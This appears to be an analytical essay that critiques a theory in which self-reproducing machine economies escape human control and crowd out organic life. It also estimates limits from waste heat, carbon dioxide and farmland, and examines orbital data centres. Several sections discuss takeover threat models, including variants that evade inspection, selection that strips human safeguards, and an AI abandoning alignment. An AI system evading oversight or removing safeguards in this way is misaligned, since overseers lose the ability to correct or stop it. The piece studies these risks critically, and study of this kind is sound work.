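Petillo says it is uncontroversial that machines and organic life are incompatible, citing the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon wafers, which would kill a person. But those conditions exist inside sealed equipment, in buildings where people work, and finished servers run well in air that people find comfortable. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and control temperature but says the danger lies in countless subtler conditions. He doesn't name one that hardware would need outdoors and that people couldn't survive.

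Rust is a stronger example for Landry's supporters, since machines would do better with less oxygen and water around them. But sealing servers in nitrogen, as Microsoft did, is far easier than stripping the oxygen from the atmosphere.

The theory is more convincing as an argument about growth. When asked about machines with carbon-based chips, whose needs might be closer to ours, its defenders answered that chimpanzees have almost the same bodily needs as people, and people still took most of their habitat. A machine population that never stopped expanding would likewise take farmland whether or not the climate suited it, so the outcome depends on whether anything could stop the expansion.

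Petillo considers the possibility that machines would stop before using up the last living places, because each new site would be worth less to them. He replies that selection acts on every part of the system all the time, and that it is up to sceptics to explain why any place would stay off limits. That would be reasonable if he were claiming only that extinction is plausible, but to show that survival is impossible he has to rule out every way the machines might stop.

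### Can control keep up with selection?

Critics and defenders mostly agree that the most important of Petillo's nine steps is the fifth, the claim that keeping a system to its original goals always takes more control than any system can have. Petillo leaves the proof to others and offers an intuition. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' movements average out. But they can't predict for long how three bodies will orbit one another, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a machine system could not predict the results of its own actions.

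But controllers don't always need to predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits a point in space where the pulls of the Sun and Earth make its orbit unstable, a case of the three-body problem, so it would drift away without correction. Its operators can't predict its path years ahead, but they keep it in place by measuring its path and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks.

In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader asked for the proof of the fifth step. Ellen asked in reply whether the reader would recognise a proof in unfamiliar notation, and said that people first had to spend time understanding the premises. Some proofs do require that, but until other people have checked this one, the impossibility is a conjecture.

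Another commenter objected that small errors don't have to build up. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by spending extra on backups, the commenter argued, and a more intelligent system should do this better. A defender of the theory cited Boeing, which had tightened its controls after two fatal crashes of the 737 Max but still delivered a plane that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. The case shows that careful organisations miss things. But one missing bolt doesn't cause others to go missing, and regulators grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them. Landry's conclusion holds only if errors copy themselves faster than anyone removes them.

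Suppose one growth-seeking variant appears each day, variants multiply by 10% a month, and inspectors remove half of them each month. The number of variants settles at about 75. If inspectors remove only 5% a month, there are about 200,000 variants after ten years, and the number keeps growing. Both cases include errors that nobody foresaw, and the outcome depends on whether variants multiply faster than inspectors remove them.

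Ellen would say that for some variants the removal rate is zero, because no inspector can detect them. This is hard to reconcile with the harm he predicts. A variant might go undetected in software, but people die when farms disappear, water becomes poisonous or the air heats up, and simple instruments can measure all of these. A control system has to detect a few large changes in time and be strong enough to reverse them, but it doesn't have to predict every effect of every part.

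His more serious reply is that selection would act on the inspectors too. Inspection uses resources and restrains growth, so the parts of the system that escape it expand at the expense of the rest. He expects selection to remove human-built safeguards, which he compares to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria. Critch similarly argued that companies whose boards keep holding meetings would lose out to rivals whose boards don't.

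Cancer arises when selection among the body's own cells escapes the body's control, and it kills many people. Yet elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people and seem to die of cancer less often, partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. This counts against Ellen's claim that control weakens as a system gains parts. Elephants acquired the protection because those that died young of cancer left fewer offspring. A single planet-wide machine system would not belong to a population that selection could act on, so it would have to design its protection before it failed.

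### Design, instinct and India's cows

One commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* argued that deliberate design works much faster than selection, and that copies of an AI could check one another's software and shut down any that had changed. This argument is convincing for accidental changes. A common kind of checksum, a short code computed from a file, misses about one in 10^77 random errors. If a trillion trillion errors happened every second for a billion years, the chance of missing even one would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

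Ellen accepts that machines can correct errors of this kind, but he doesn't think the method works for vaguer faults, such as a program that has learned something false or factories that affect one another in unexpected ways. A checksum can show that a file has changed but not whether the change was good, and a system that learns has to change. He also argues that selection tests an organism against everything around it, while designers test only what they think of. Engineers invented the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't clean or heal itself.

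Another critic asked why an AI couldn't have a lasting aversion to pollution, like the one people acquire through toilet training. Ellen answered that children evolved to listen to the adults they depend on, that a child stops growing, and that a child's accident ruins only a floor, while machines could ruin the planet. These differences are real, but they show only that machines wouldn't acquire the aversion the way children do, and designers might still build it in.

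The same critic suggested that a machine culture could protect living things as Hindu culture protects cows, which people could eat but mostly don't. Ellen made several replies:

- Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms.
- Cows need much the same environment as people, and people benefit from keeping them.
- Some people in India do slaughter or export cattle.
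- Machines would have to restrain themselves at a rate of virtually 100%, because any group that didn't could keep growing.

Hinduism's four thousand years are eight times as long as Landry gives the machines, but Ellen could fairly count in generations instead. That history covers about 160 human generations, and machines that rebuilt themselves monthly would go through 160 generations in just over 13 years. He is also right that the cow is useful. A family with no land can own one and let it graze on other people's land, so the custom helps the poor as well as the cows.

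His last reply is weaker. Some people in India break the rule, but the country still has about 190 million cattle because others enforce it. A machine culture would need near-perfect restraint only if the machines that obeyed did nothing about those that didn't.

Landry makes a similar demand of any physical separation between people and machines. He argues that people would need a barrier around their part of the world that only machines could build and maintain. It would have to be perfect forever, because a single hole would let in machines that multiply until nothing organic is left. People would have no labour, ideas or anything else to offer in return for its upkeep. This lack of payment is a serious problem, and it also follows from Kulveit's and Barnett's economics. It is doubtful that the barrier must be perfect, because machines that can build it can presumably also repair it and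 clear out whatever got through.

Ellen limits the theory to machines built from standardised parts. A commenter proposed that an AI that understood the danger could move onto wetware, which is computing hardware made of living tissue. Ellen replied that such an AI would no longer be artificial in his sense.

Another commenter suggested that an AI which cared about people would foresee that it was going to become dangerous and shut itself down, like a villager bitten by a werewolf. A defender of the theory answered that an AI which found alignment impossible might give up on it and pursue something else, and that it was simpler to assume the AI had never been aligned. That assumption gives up the most distinctive part of the theory, which was meant to apply even to systems that start out safe.

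Landry and Ellen make a good case that if machines ever reproduce without people, vary and compete, those that put more resources into growth will tend to become more common, and goals that get in the way of growth will need constant protection. They haven't shown that this protection must fail. It could easily fail if the machines competed under many different owners, or if no person or trusted AI could still switch parts of the system off.

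Petillo thinks industry run by people has a chance of not destroying the natural world because people know they depend on it. The history of pollution only partly supports this, since DuPont polluted even though its executives needed clean water. Laws, lawsuits and public anger did much to restrain polluters, and people could use them to restrain machines too, as long as they have the power to do so.

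### Lovelock's cool planet

Lovelock was best known for Gaia theory, which treats Earth's living things, air, oceans and rocks as one system that regulates itself. He argued that life had kept the planet cool while the Sun grew about 20% brighter over 3.5 billion years. Plants draw carbon dioxide from the air, and tiny sea creatures use it to build shells that become chalk and limestone. Trees also cool themselves by evaporating water. According to the NZ Herald, he liked to compare a conifer with a slate roof on a hot day.

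Lovelock's "cyborgs" are engineered beings with no flesh, descended from today's AI. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) writes that people need not fear them because, "initially at least", the cyborgs will need the whole organic world to keep Earth cool. He concludes that "Gaia will keep the peace". In an interview with Science Focus, he said the cyborgs' own interests would oblige them to help with the cooling.

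In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47 °C, compared with about 15 °C today. Warm seas release water vapour, which traps heat and warms the seas further. Beyond some point, he thought, this process would become irreversible and Earth would end up like Venus, where even silicon-based intelligence could not last. He considered an average of 47 °C very unlikely in the foreseeable future, though he wondered whether 30 °C might be a tipping point.

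If Lovelock is right, machines and people share an interest in avoiding a runaway greenhouse effect, but this protects people very little. A wide range of global average temperatures between 15 °C and 30 °C would be difficult for machines but deadly for many people. Lovelock's limit would give an AI-run economy no reason to stop the warming at 20 °C.

### Do machines need forests, or only cooling?

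Destroying the living world would itself warm the planet. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and soils hold perhaps four times as much. If all the plants rotted or burned, they would add roughly 210 parts per million of carbon dioxide to today's 425. At the common estimate of about 3 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, Earth would warm by about 1.7 °C. Losing all the soil carbon as well would bring the total warming to around 5 °C, or somewhat less once the oceans had absorbed their share. Earth's average temperature would then be about 20 °C, which would be catastrophic for people but well below either of Lovelock's limits.

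The slower cooling that life provides matters even less on any timescale a planner would use. At the rate Lovelock gives, the Sun brightens by about 1% every 175 million years, while Landry expects the machines to end organic life in less than 500 years.

Machines could also cool Earth without living things. Cutting the sunlight that Earth absorbs by less than 2% would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so, because its sulphur formed a haze that reflected sunlight. An industrial system much larger than today's could copy this effect or put shades in space. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to use other kinds of geoengineering alongside life, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. A planet cooled in this way could still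 lack farms. One point in favour of Lovelock's view is that forests and plankton repair themselves and cool the planet without maintenance, whereas a haze needs constant topping up, but forests also occupy land that machines might use.

Even if machines needed living things to cool Earth, they might not need people. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a sceptical review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, makes this objection and raises the possibility that the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia. Lovelock compared the live humans that cyborgs might collect to the plants at Kew Gardens. A planet managed for its forests and plankton would have breathable air, rain and a mild climate, so some people could live there. It might not have room for eight billion, because machines using land to get the most cooling from each hectare could replace wheat fields with trees.

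Lovelock and Landry both argue from natural selection but disagree about the direction in which it would change the environment. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with black and white daisies under a slowly brightening sun. While the planet is cold, black daisies spread and warm it by absorbing sunlight. When it gets hot, white daisies take over and cool it by reflecting sunlight. This keeps the temperature within the range daisies can survive, without any planning on their part.

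Regulation works in Daisyworld because the changes that help each daisy also push the planet towards what all daisies need. Landry expects the changes that help machines to push the planet away from what people need. The direction of selection depends on which species is changing the environment, and Daisyworld contains nothing like a machine that does equally well at 15 °C and 25 °C. Watson later moved away from Lovelock's view that a living planet naturally regulates its climate. He suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable, so Earth's long stability doesn't guarantee that life will keep it stable in future.

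Lovelock didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He imagined that the cyborgs might later replace plants with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit, and he wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die", according to Euronews (2019). His reassurance therefore covers only a first stage of unknown length, after which he and Landry expect much the same outcome. Lovelock thought people should be proud as well as sad about it, though he didn't expect the cyborgs to grieve.

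Earth might also stay livable if the machines left. One of Ellen's critics pointed out that they would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would avoid the expense of the journey and could spread into the space the others left. Staying is cheaper at today's launch prices, but it might not be for machines that built their own rockets and mined asteroids for parts.

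## How much machine growth could Earth take before people could not live on it?

If machines stayed on Earth and kept multiplying, they would eventually reach a limit, whatever their goals. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as waste heat. A chip warms the air around it, and a lorry warms the air, its brakes and the road. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog, Do the Math. Using coal, gas and uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, which adds heat on top of what arrives from the Sun. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

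DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes writers who call this the Kelvin limit and point out that it would apply even with an infinite source of energy. Fusion power, for example, would release no carbon dioxide but would still add new heat.

### A hundredfold rise in energy use

People used about 180,000 TWh of energy in 2022, an average of roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, which adds about 0.0001 watts per square metre.

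If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has nearly the same effect, so Earth would eventually warm by about 3 °C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. The oceans would delay much of this warming for decades. At 3% growth a year, energy use would take about 155 years to rise a hundredfold. If it doubled every year, the same rise would take less than seven years.

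Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, put the danger much closer, with a "6.5-Year Countdown" in their subtitle that they link to the rapid growth of AI agents. For data centres alone to add even 1 watt per square metre in that time, their electricity use would have to double every six months. In 2025 it grew by only 17%. Earth might have a tipping point at a lower level of heating, but greenhouse gases would then almost certainly cause that much heating before data centres did.

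### Balbi and Lingam's calculation

The astrophysicist Amedeo Balbi and the astrobiologist Manasvi Lingam wanted to know how long any technological civilisation could keep growing on a planet like Earth. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), they start from the balance between the heat a planet absorbs and the heat it radiates. For small amounts of waste heat, the balance gives a simple rule:

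*ΔT / T = Q / [S (1 − A)]*

*ΔT* is the warming and *T* is the planet's temperature before it, 288 kelvin (15 °C) for Earth. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. For 4 watts of waste heat per square metre, the rule gives a warming of 1.2 °C.

That is less than half of the 3 °C above because the rule leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer seas release. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their model underestimates the warming. For heat from industry in the US and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while an earlier climate simulation gave 0.44–0.54 °C.

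They then chose two danger points. The first is a warming of 6 °C, which other researchers' models suggest could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity if it came quickly. The second is 42 °C, at which a planet would begin to lose its oceans to space. In their model, reaching the first takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times today's energy use, and reaching the second takes about 4,300 times today's use. With the missing feedbacks included, 6 °C of warming would take only about 200 times today's use.

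Balbi and Lingam start their calculation in 1800, when people used about 6,000 TWh of energy a year. If that use grew by 1% a year, Earth would warm by 6 °C after roughly 970 years and by 42 °C after nearly 1,200. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows at around that rate would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The starting level makes little difference, because energy use growing at that rate increases tenfold in about 230 years.

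A separate estimate in the same paper seems to contain a mistake. Balbi and Lingam ask how much extra heat would move a planet from the cold edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which liquid water can exist, to the hot edge. Their limit on a civilisation's energy use works out at 0.6–2 watts per square metre, which is less than greenhouse gases already trap on Earth. They appear to have measured the width of the zone in multiples of Earth's sunlight and then treated it as watts. Correcting this raises the limit to at least 900 watts per square metre, and the time needed to reach it at 1% growth from about 600 years to about 1,350. The mistake doesn't affect their calculations for 6 °C and 42 °C.

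### Why solar panels add less heat

Most sunlight that falls on the ground turns into heat with or without a solar panel, so a panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam describe an ideal case in which a perfectly black panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power. The panel adds as heat only the 30% of sunlight that Earth normally reflects, so each watt of power adds 0.3 watts of heat, compared with 1 watt for each watt from fuel or nuclear reactions.

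A solar panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity intercepts 5 watts of sunlight for every watt it delivers. If the ground reflected 30% of the light and the panel reflects 10%, the panel adds 1 watt of heat for each watt of electricity. Over dark ground, it adds almost none. A nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, counting the heat from using it, and an efficient gas plant releases about 2. An economy that ran on solar power could therefore use at least two or three times as much electricity as one that ran on gas or nuclear power, while adding the same amount of heat.

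### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Whether the heat limit is centuries or a few years away depends almost entirely on how fast the economy grows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery makers buy steel. He combines the tables with data on the equipment each industry owns to calculate how quickly all the factories, mines and power plants together could build a copy of themselves.

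A fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 and no new technology would double in size in about a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are no use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With full automation, factories could also build the robots that staff them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, who also assumed full automation, reached a similar growth rate in 2025.

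Binder also estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and that one using solar and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories can use better combinations of existing and older production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* considers solar panels as thin as the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over crops. They would last only a year, but in about ten days they would generate as much energy as it took to build them and their power lines. Energy supply could then double in weeks, though the design depends on cells and batteries that nobody yet makes at scale.

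| Growth in energy use | Time to rise 100-fold (about 4 watts per square metre) | Time to rise 500-fold (6 °C in Balbi and Lingam's model) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 233 years | 314 years |
| 3% a year | 156 years | 210 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| Doubling every 20 months | 11 years | 15 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 9 years |

### Reasons to expect slower growth

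*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* examines physical obstacles to growth, including the decline in ore quality as mines use up the best deposits. The average copper content of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and an economy five times larger would have to use ore of about 0.25%. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need twice as much equipment for each tonne of metal. Mining is only about 1% of output, so this would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of what is left.

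Construction time matters more when growth is fast. If a factory takes two years to build, an economy that doubles every ten months gives up more than one doubling of output while it waits. Binder expects robots working around the clock to finish most buildings in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

The change would also start slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too little machinery and raw metal to switch quickly to rapid growth. Even with full automation, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every one or two years, it would reach a hundred times today's level 11 to 15 years from the start.

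Actual growth is far slower. World electricity use is growing by about 3.6% a year, which would double it in 20 years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but factories made only about 16,000 in 2025. Suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, could currently support about 500,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

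Governments can refuse permits, as Loudoun County and New York have done for data centres. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that a place which allowed it would soon be so much richer that "someone would say yes". This is a good reason to doubt that one country's refusal would stop machine growth. But large power plants and mines still need local land, roads and transmission lines, and a few years' delay in each place would slow growth a lot.

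Economists also question whether doubling the machines would double output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces some of the fastest forecasts to a model in which returns to investment never diminish. Binder uses records of real industries instead of that model, but he assumes in his tables that each new factory is as productive as the last. That assumption fails once land becomes scarce, as Barnett's argument about wages showed.

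Demand may also limit growth. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the goods if people still controlled the economy. Another answered that countries could put unlimited production into an arms race. If the owners wanted only comfort and entertainment, they would probably stop expanding long before energy use had risen a hundredfold. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since all of Binder's growth rates start after AI has replaced human labour.

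### Which limits would come first?

Waste heat is unlikely to be the first limit people notice, because burning fuel and covering land cause trouble sooner. For each resource, the comparison below assumes that an economy gets all its energy from the source that strains that resource most.

| Limit | Level that would cause serious harm | At 3% growth a year | If energy use doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
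| Carbon dioxide | Another 2 watts per square metre of trapped heat, about 1.5 °C | About 40 years | 5–6 years |
| Farmland | Solar farms outgrow all the world's barren land | 80–140 years | 3.5–6 years |
| Waste heat | 4 watts per square metre, eventually about 3 °C | About 155 years | Under 7 years |
| Oxygen | Less than 19.5% of the air | Fuel runs out first | Fuel runs out first |

At ordinary growth rates, carbon dioxide would become a problem before waste heat does, because it accumulates. The heat from burning a tonne of coal escapes to space within months, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and keeps trapping heat. After 40 years of 3% annual growth, waste heat would still be below 0.15 watts per square metre. If fuel use doubled every year, carbon dioxide would have much less time to build up, and by the time it had added 2 watts per square metre, waste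 heat would be adding between 1 and 2.

How much farmland solar panels would displace depends on how tightly developers pack them. The world has about 2.8 billion hectares of desert, bare rock and other barren land. Covering all of it with panels would supply about 11 times the energy people use now at the spacing of today's solar farms, or about 56 times with the dense, efficient panels that Binder assumes. Beyond that, new panels would have to go on pasture, forest or cropland. Even with the dense panels, a hundredfold increase in energy use would cover about a third of all land, three times the area of the world's cropland. Developers would probably start taking good farmland before then.

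Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher ceiling. It estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. From today's 20 TW, that would take roughly twice all the sunlight that falls on land, so most of the panels would have to float on the oceans. People could not live on such a planet, though the estimate may be a limit on what physics allows.

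Fresh water is more a local problem than a global one. Removing the salt from seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the water that people take from rivers and wells would take about 8% of the energy people use today. An economy with a hundred times as much energy could easily supply this, but it would also have to pipe the water inland.

When energy use grows by 3% a year, people have decades between one limit and the next to notice a problem and pass laws. If it doubles every year, carbon, farmland and heat all become serious problems within about four years of one another. A government that spent five years agreeing on a rule about solar farms could then find that the climate had become the more urgent problem.

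### Why oxygen comes last

Critch's production web story lists oxygen among the resources that automated companies would use up. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning fossil fuels uses about 39 billion tonnes a year, so at today's rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years.

Measurements suggest an even longer time. The Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that between 1992 and 2009 the air over La Jolla, California, lost 0.0019% of its oxygen a year, with similar losses at its other stations. At that rate, the supply would last more than 50,000 years. The loss was this small partly because people burned less fuel then than they do now and partly because growing plants put some oxygen back.

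Low oxygen would harm people long before the oxygen ran out. US regulators set the threshold for oxygen-deficient air at 19.5%. Burning fuel at today's rate would take about 2,000 years to reach that level, but the fuel would run out first, even if consumption grew faster. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, a high estimate of what people could ever extract, would use less than 2% of the oxygen in the air. If every plant died and all the soil's carbon rotted, that would use about another 0.5%. In either case, the climate would be catastrophic while the air was still breathable.

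### What could change the order

Oxygen loss would rank higher on the list only if machines removed the gas deliberately, perhaps to stop their equipment from rusting. Industrial plants use roughly 200 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne of oxygen from air. Removing half of the atmosphere's oxygen, which would leave most people unable to survive, would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 670 years, or in about seven years if energy use were a hundred times greater. The machines would then have to keep the oxygen out of the air. As a liquid, it would fill more than 20 times the volume of North America's Great Lakes, and binding it into rock would mean crushing enormous amounts of stone. Sealing the equipment in nitrogen, as Microsoft did, would take far less energy.

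The limit depends on the energy source. Replacing coal with solar power takes more land. Nuclear and fusion plants need less land than solar but add more heat. If fusion became cheap, waste heat could become a problem before a shortage of farmland did. Machines could remove carbon dioxide from the air, but that would use energy and add more heat.

Reflecting sunlight with a haze or with shades in space would delay the heat limit, but dimmer sunlight would reduce the output of solar panels and the growth of some crops. Balbi and Lingam also suggest that a civilisation could slow its growth. Cutting the rate from 2% to 1% would double the time it took to reach any given level of heat. They also suggest moving energy use off the planet, so that machines radiate their heat straight into space.

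## Would moving computing into space end the competition?

Balbi and Lingam suggested moving energy use off the planet to avoid overheating it. Companies have begun trying this with AI for more immediate reasons. Orbit has no queue for a grid connection and no neighbours to object. SpaceX has promoted its "infinite real estate" as a way to escape the backlash against data centres on the ground, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*

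An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and cool themselves by radiating heat into space. If such satellites did most of the world's computing, AI companies would have less reason to compete with people for fields, rivers and power lines.

### Sunlight, lasers and links to the ground

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, which follows the line between day and night. A satellite there is almost always in sunlight. Earth's bulge at the equator rotates the orbit once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who set out Google's design, write that a solar panel in this orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at mid-latitude on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on the ground.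 Nobody has found a cheap way to beam that energy down to Earth, so the satellites would use the electricity for computing and send down only the results.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Google's researchers think each link between satellites must carry about 10 terabits a second, while commercial satellite lasers manage at most 0.1. The power a laser delivers falls with the square of the distance, so the researchers would fly the satellites close together. Their example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with some neighbours 100–200 metres apart. In a laboratory, they sent 0.8 terabits a second each way over a short distance.

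SpaceX wants the same speed from clusters of about ten satellites, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that TechCrunch expects SpaceX's satellites to orbit too far apart to share work effectively.

Links to the ground are slower, because clouds block lasers and many satellites have to share each ground station. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares jobs by how much data they must send between space and Earth for each unit of energy they use (Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*). Sorting satellite images suits orbit because the data are already there, and a long training run does too if the company loads the data beforehand. A service that answers people quickly from large stores of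 data on Earth is poorly suited to orbit. But Google's chip tests suggested that radiation errors could affect training most. Some data centres would therefore probably stay on the ground even if orbit became cheap.

### How large a radiator has to be

A server on Earth passes its heat to air or water, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Each square metre of surface radiates *εσT⁴* watts, where *ε* measures how well the surface emits heat (1 is perfect), *σ* is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvin, a good surface with an *ε* of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square metre. A thin panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel radiates about 1,250 watts. A satellite that uses 150 kilowatts therefore needs at least 120 square metres of panel, a little less than half a tennis court.

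A real radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun, from Earth and from the rest of the satellite. Turyshev includes this heat in the formula *A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)*, where *A* is the radiating surface, *P* is the heat to remove, *η* accounts for anything blocking the surface's view of space, and *q* is the heat each square metre absorbs. A radiator that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits has to be 25% larger, and one that absorbs 40% has to be 67% larger, so the 120 square metres would become 150 or 200. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids most of the sunlight, but Earth also gives off heat, and from 650 kilometres up it fills nearly 30% of the sky.

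Raising a radiator's temperature in kelvin by 10% cuts the area it needs by almost a third, but heat flows to it only if the chips are hotter. The coolant in NVIDIA's Rubin servers leaves the chips at about 55 °C, which is too cool to keep a radiator at 60 °C. At 50 °C, the minimum radiator area would be about 135 square metres. Turyshev's example of a one-megawatt satellite needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface, including the area needed for absorbed heat and the satellite's own power use. Scaled down to 150 kilowatts, that is 375 square metres, or about 190 square metres of panel if both faces radiate.

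Weight is a bigger problem than area. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed 170–360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators like those on the International Space Station. At those rates, a 150-kilowatt satellite would need less than one tonne of carbon-fibre panels or more than 11 tonnes of the station's type. Nobody has deployed such light panels at the size an orbital data centre would need. Debris can also puncture radiators, and larger ones are hit more often, so designers have to divide them into sections that can fail separately, which adds weight.

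### What has flown and what companies have planned

The startup Starcloud put an NVIDIA H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model there, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. The satellite's solar panels produce about one kilowatt, and it can run only one chip at a time, for 15 or 20 minutes. Scripps News reports that the chips must stop to cool down, while The Vanguard USA attributes the stops to the chips' demand for power.

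In late October the satellite used Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, to write a haiku. Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls this the first AI response from one of Google's data-centre-class chips in orbit. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027. One rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips needs more than 200 times as much power as the satellite now flying.

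SpaceX's plans are far larger, but it has not flown an orbital data centre. In June 2026 it unveiled AI1, a 150-kilowatt satellite with a 70-metre wingspan and a liquid-filled radiator. The headline of The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) is misleading, because SpaceX had only shown the design. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites' use of radio, authorised Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites. Each would generate up to 250 kilowatts. Together they could generate 250 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity the IEA expects all the world's data centres to have in 2030.

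SpaceX hopes to launch the first satellites in 2027. The licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035 and 500,000 by 2038, according to the Romanian article *SpaceX primește aprobarea pentru un milion de sateliți*. NVIDIA has announced a computing platform for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

The FCC did not require a bond, a sum that an operator forfeits if it fails to deploy. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip lifespan. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC over the project. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists other applications, from Starcloud for 88,000 satellites and from Blue Origin for 51,600. Filing an application costs little compared with building a fleet, so these numbers are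 better evidence of the companies' interest than of their ability to build one.

### What computing in orbit costs

Google's researchers divided the cost of launching a satellite by the power its panels would supply over five years. They used a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts. At $3,600 a kilogram, the launch costs about $14,700 for each kilowatt-year, which is one kilowatt supplied for a year. American data centres pay $570–3,000 for that much electricity. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost about $810 per kilowatt-year.

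This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, the chips, and the data centre on the ground, so it shows only that launch could stop being the main obstacle, not that computing in orbit would be cheaper. Heavier satellites also cost more to launch. For the least efficient one considered, launch would still cost $7,500 per kilowatt-year at $200 a kilogram.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's launch price had fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. The Free Press Journal puts current launch prices at $1,500–2,900 a kilogram. At the rate Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found, the price would take nearly ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes, to fall from $1,800 to $200 a kilogram. Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, would need 1,800 flights to carry that much, or 180 a year until about 2035. Regulators have approved or cleared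 about 145 Starship launches a year, by Canales's count, and the rocket had reached orbit twice by December 2026.

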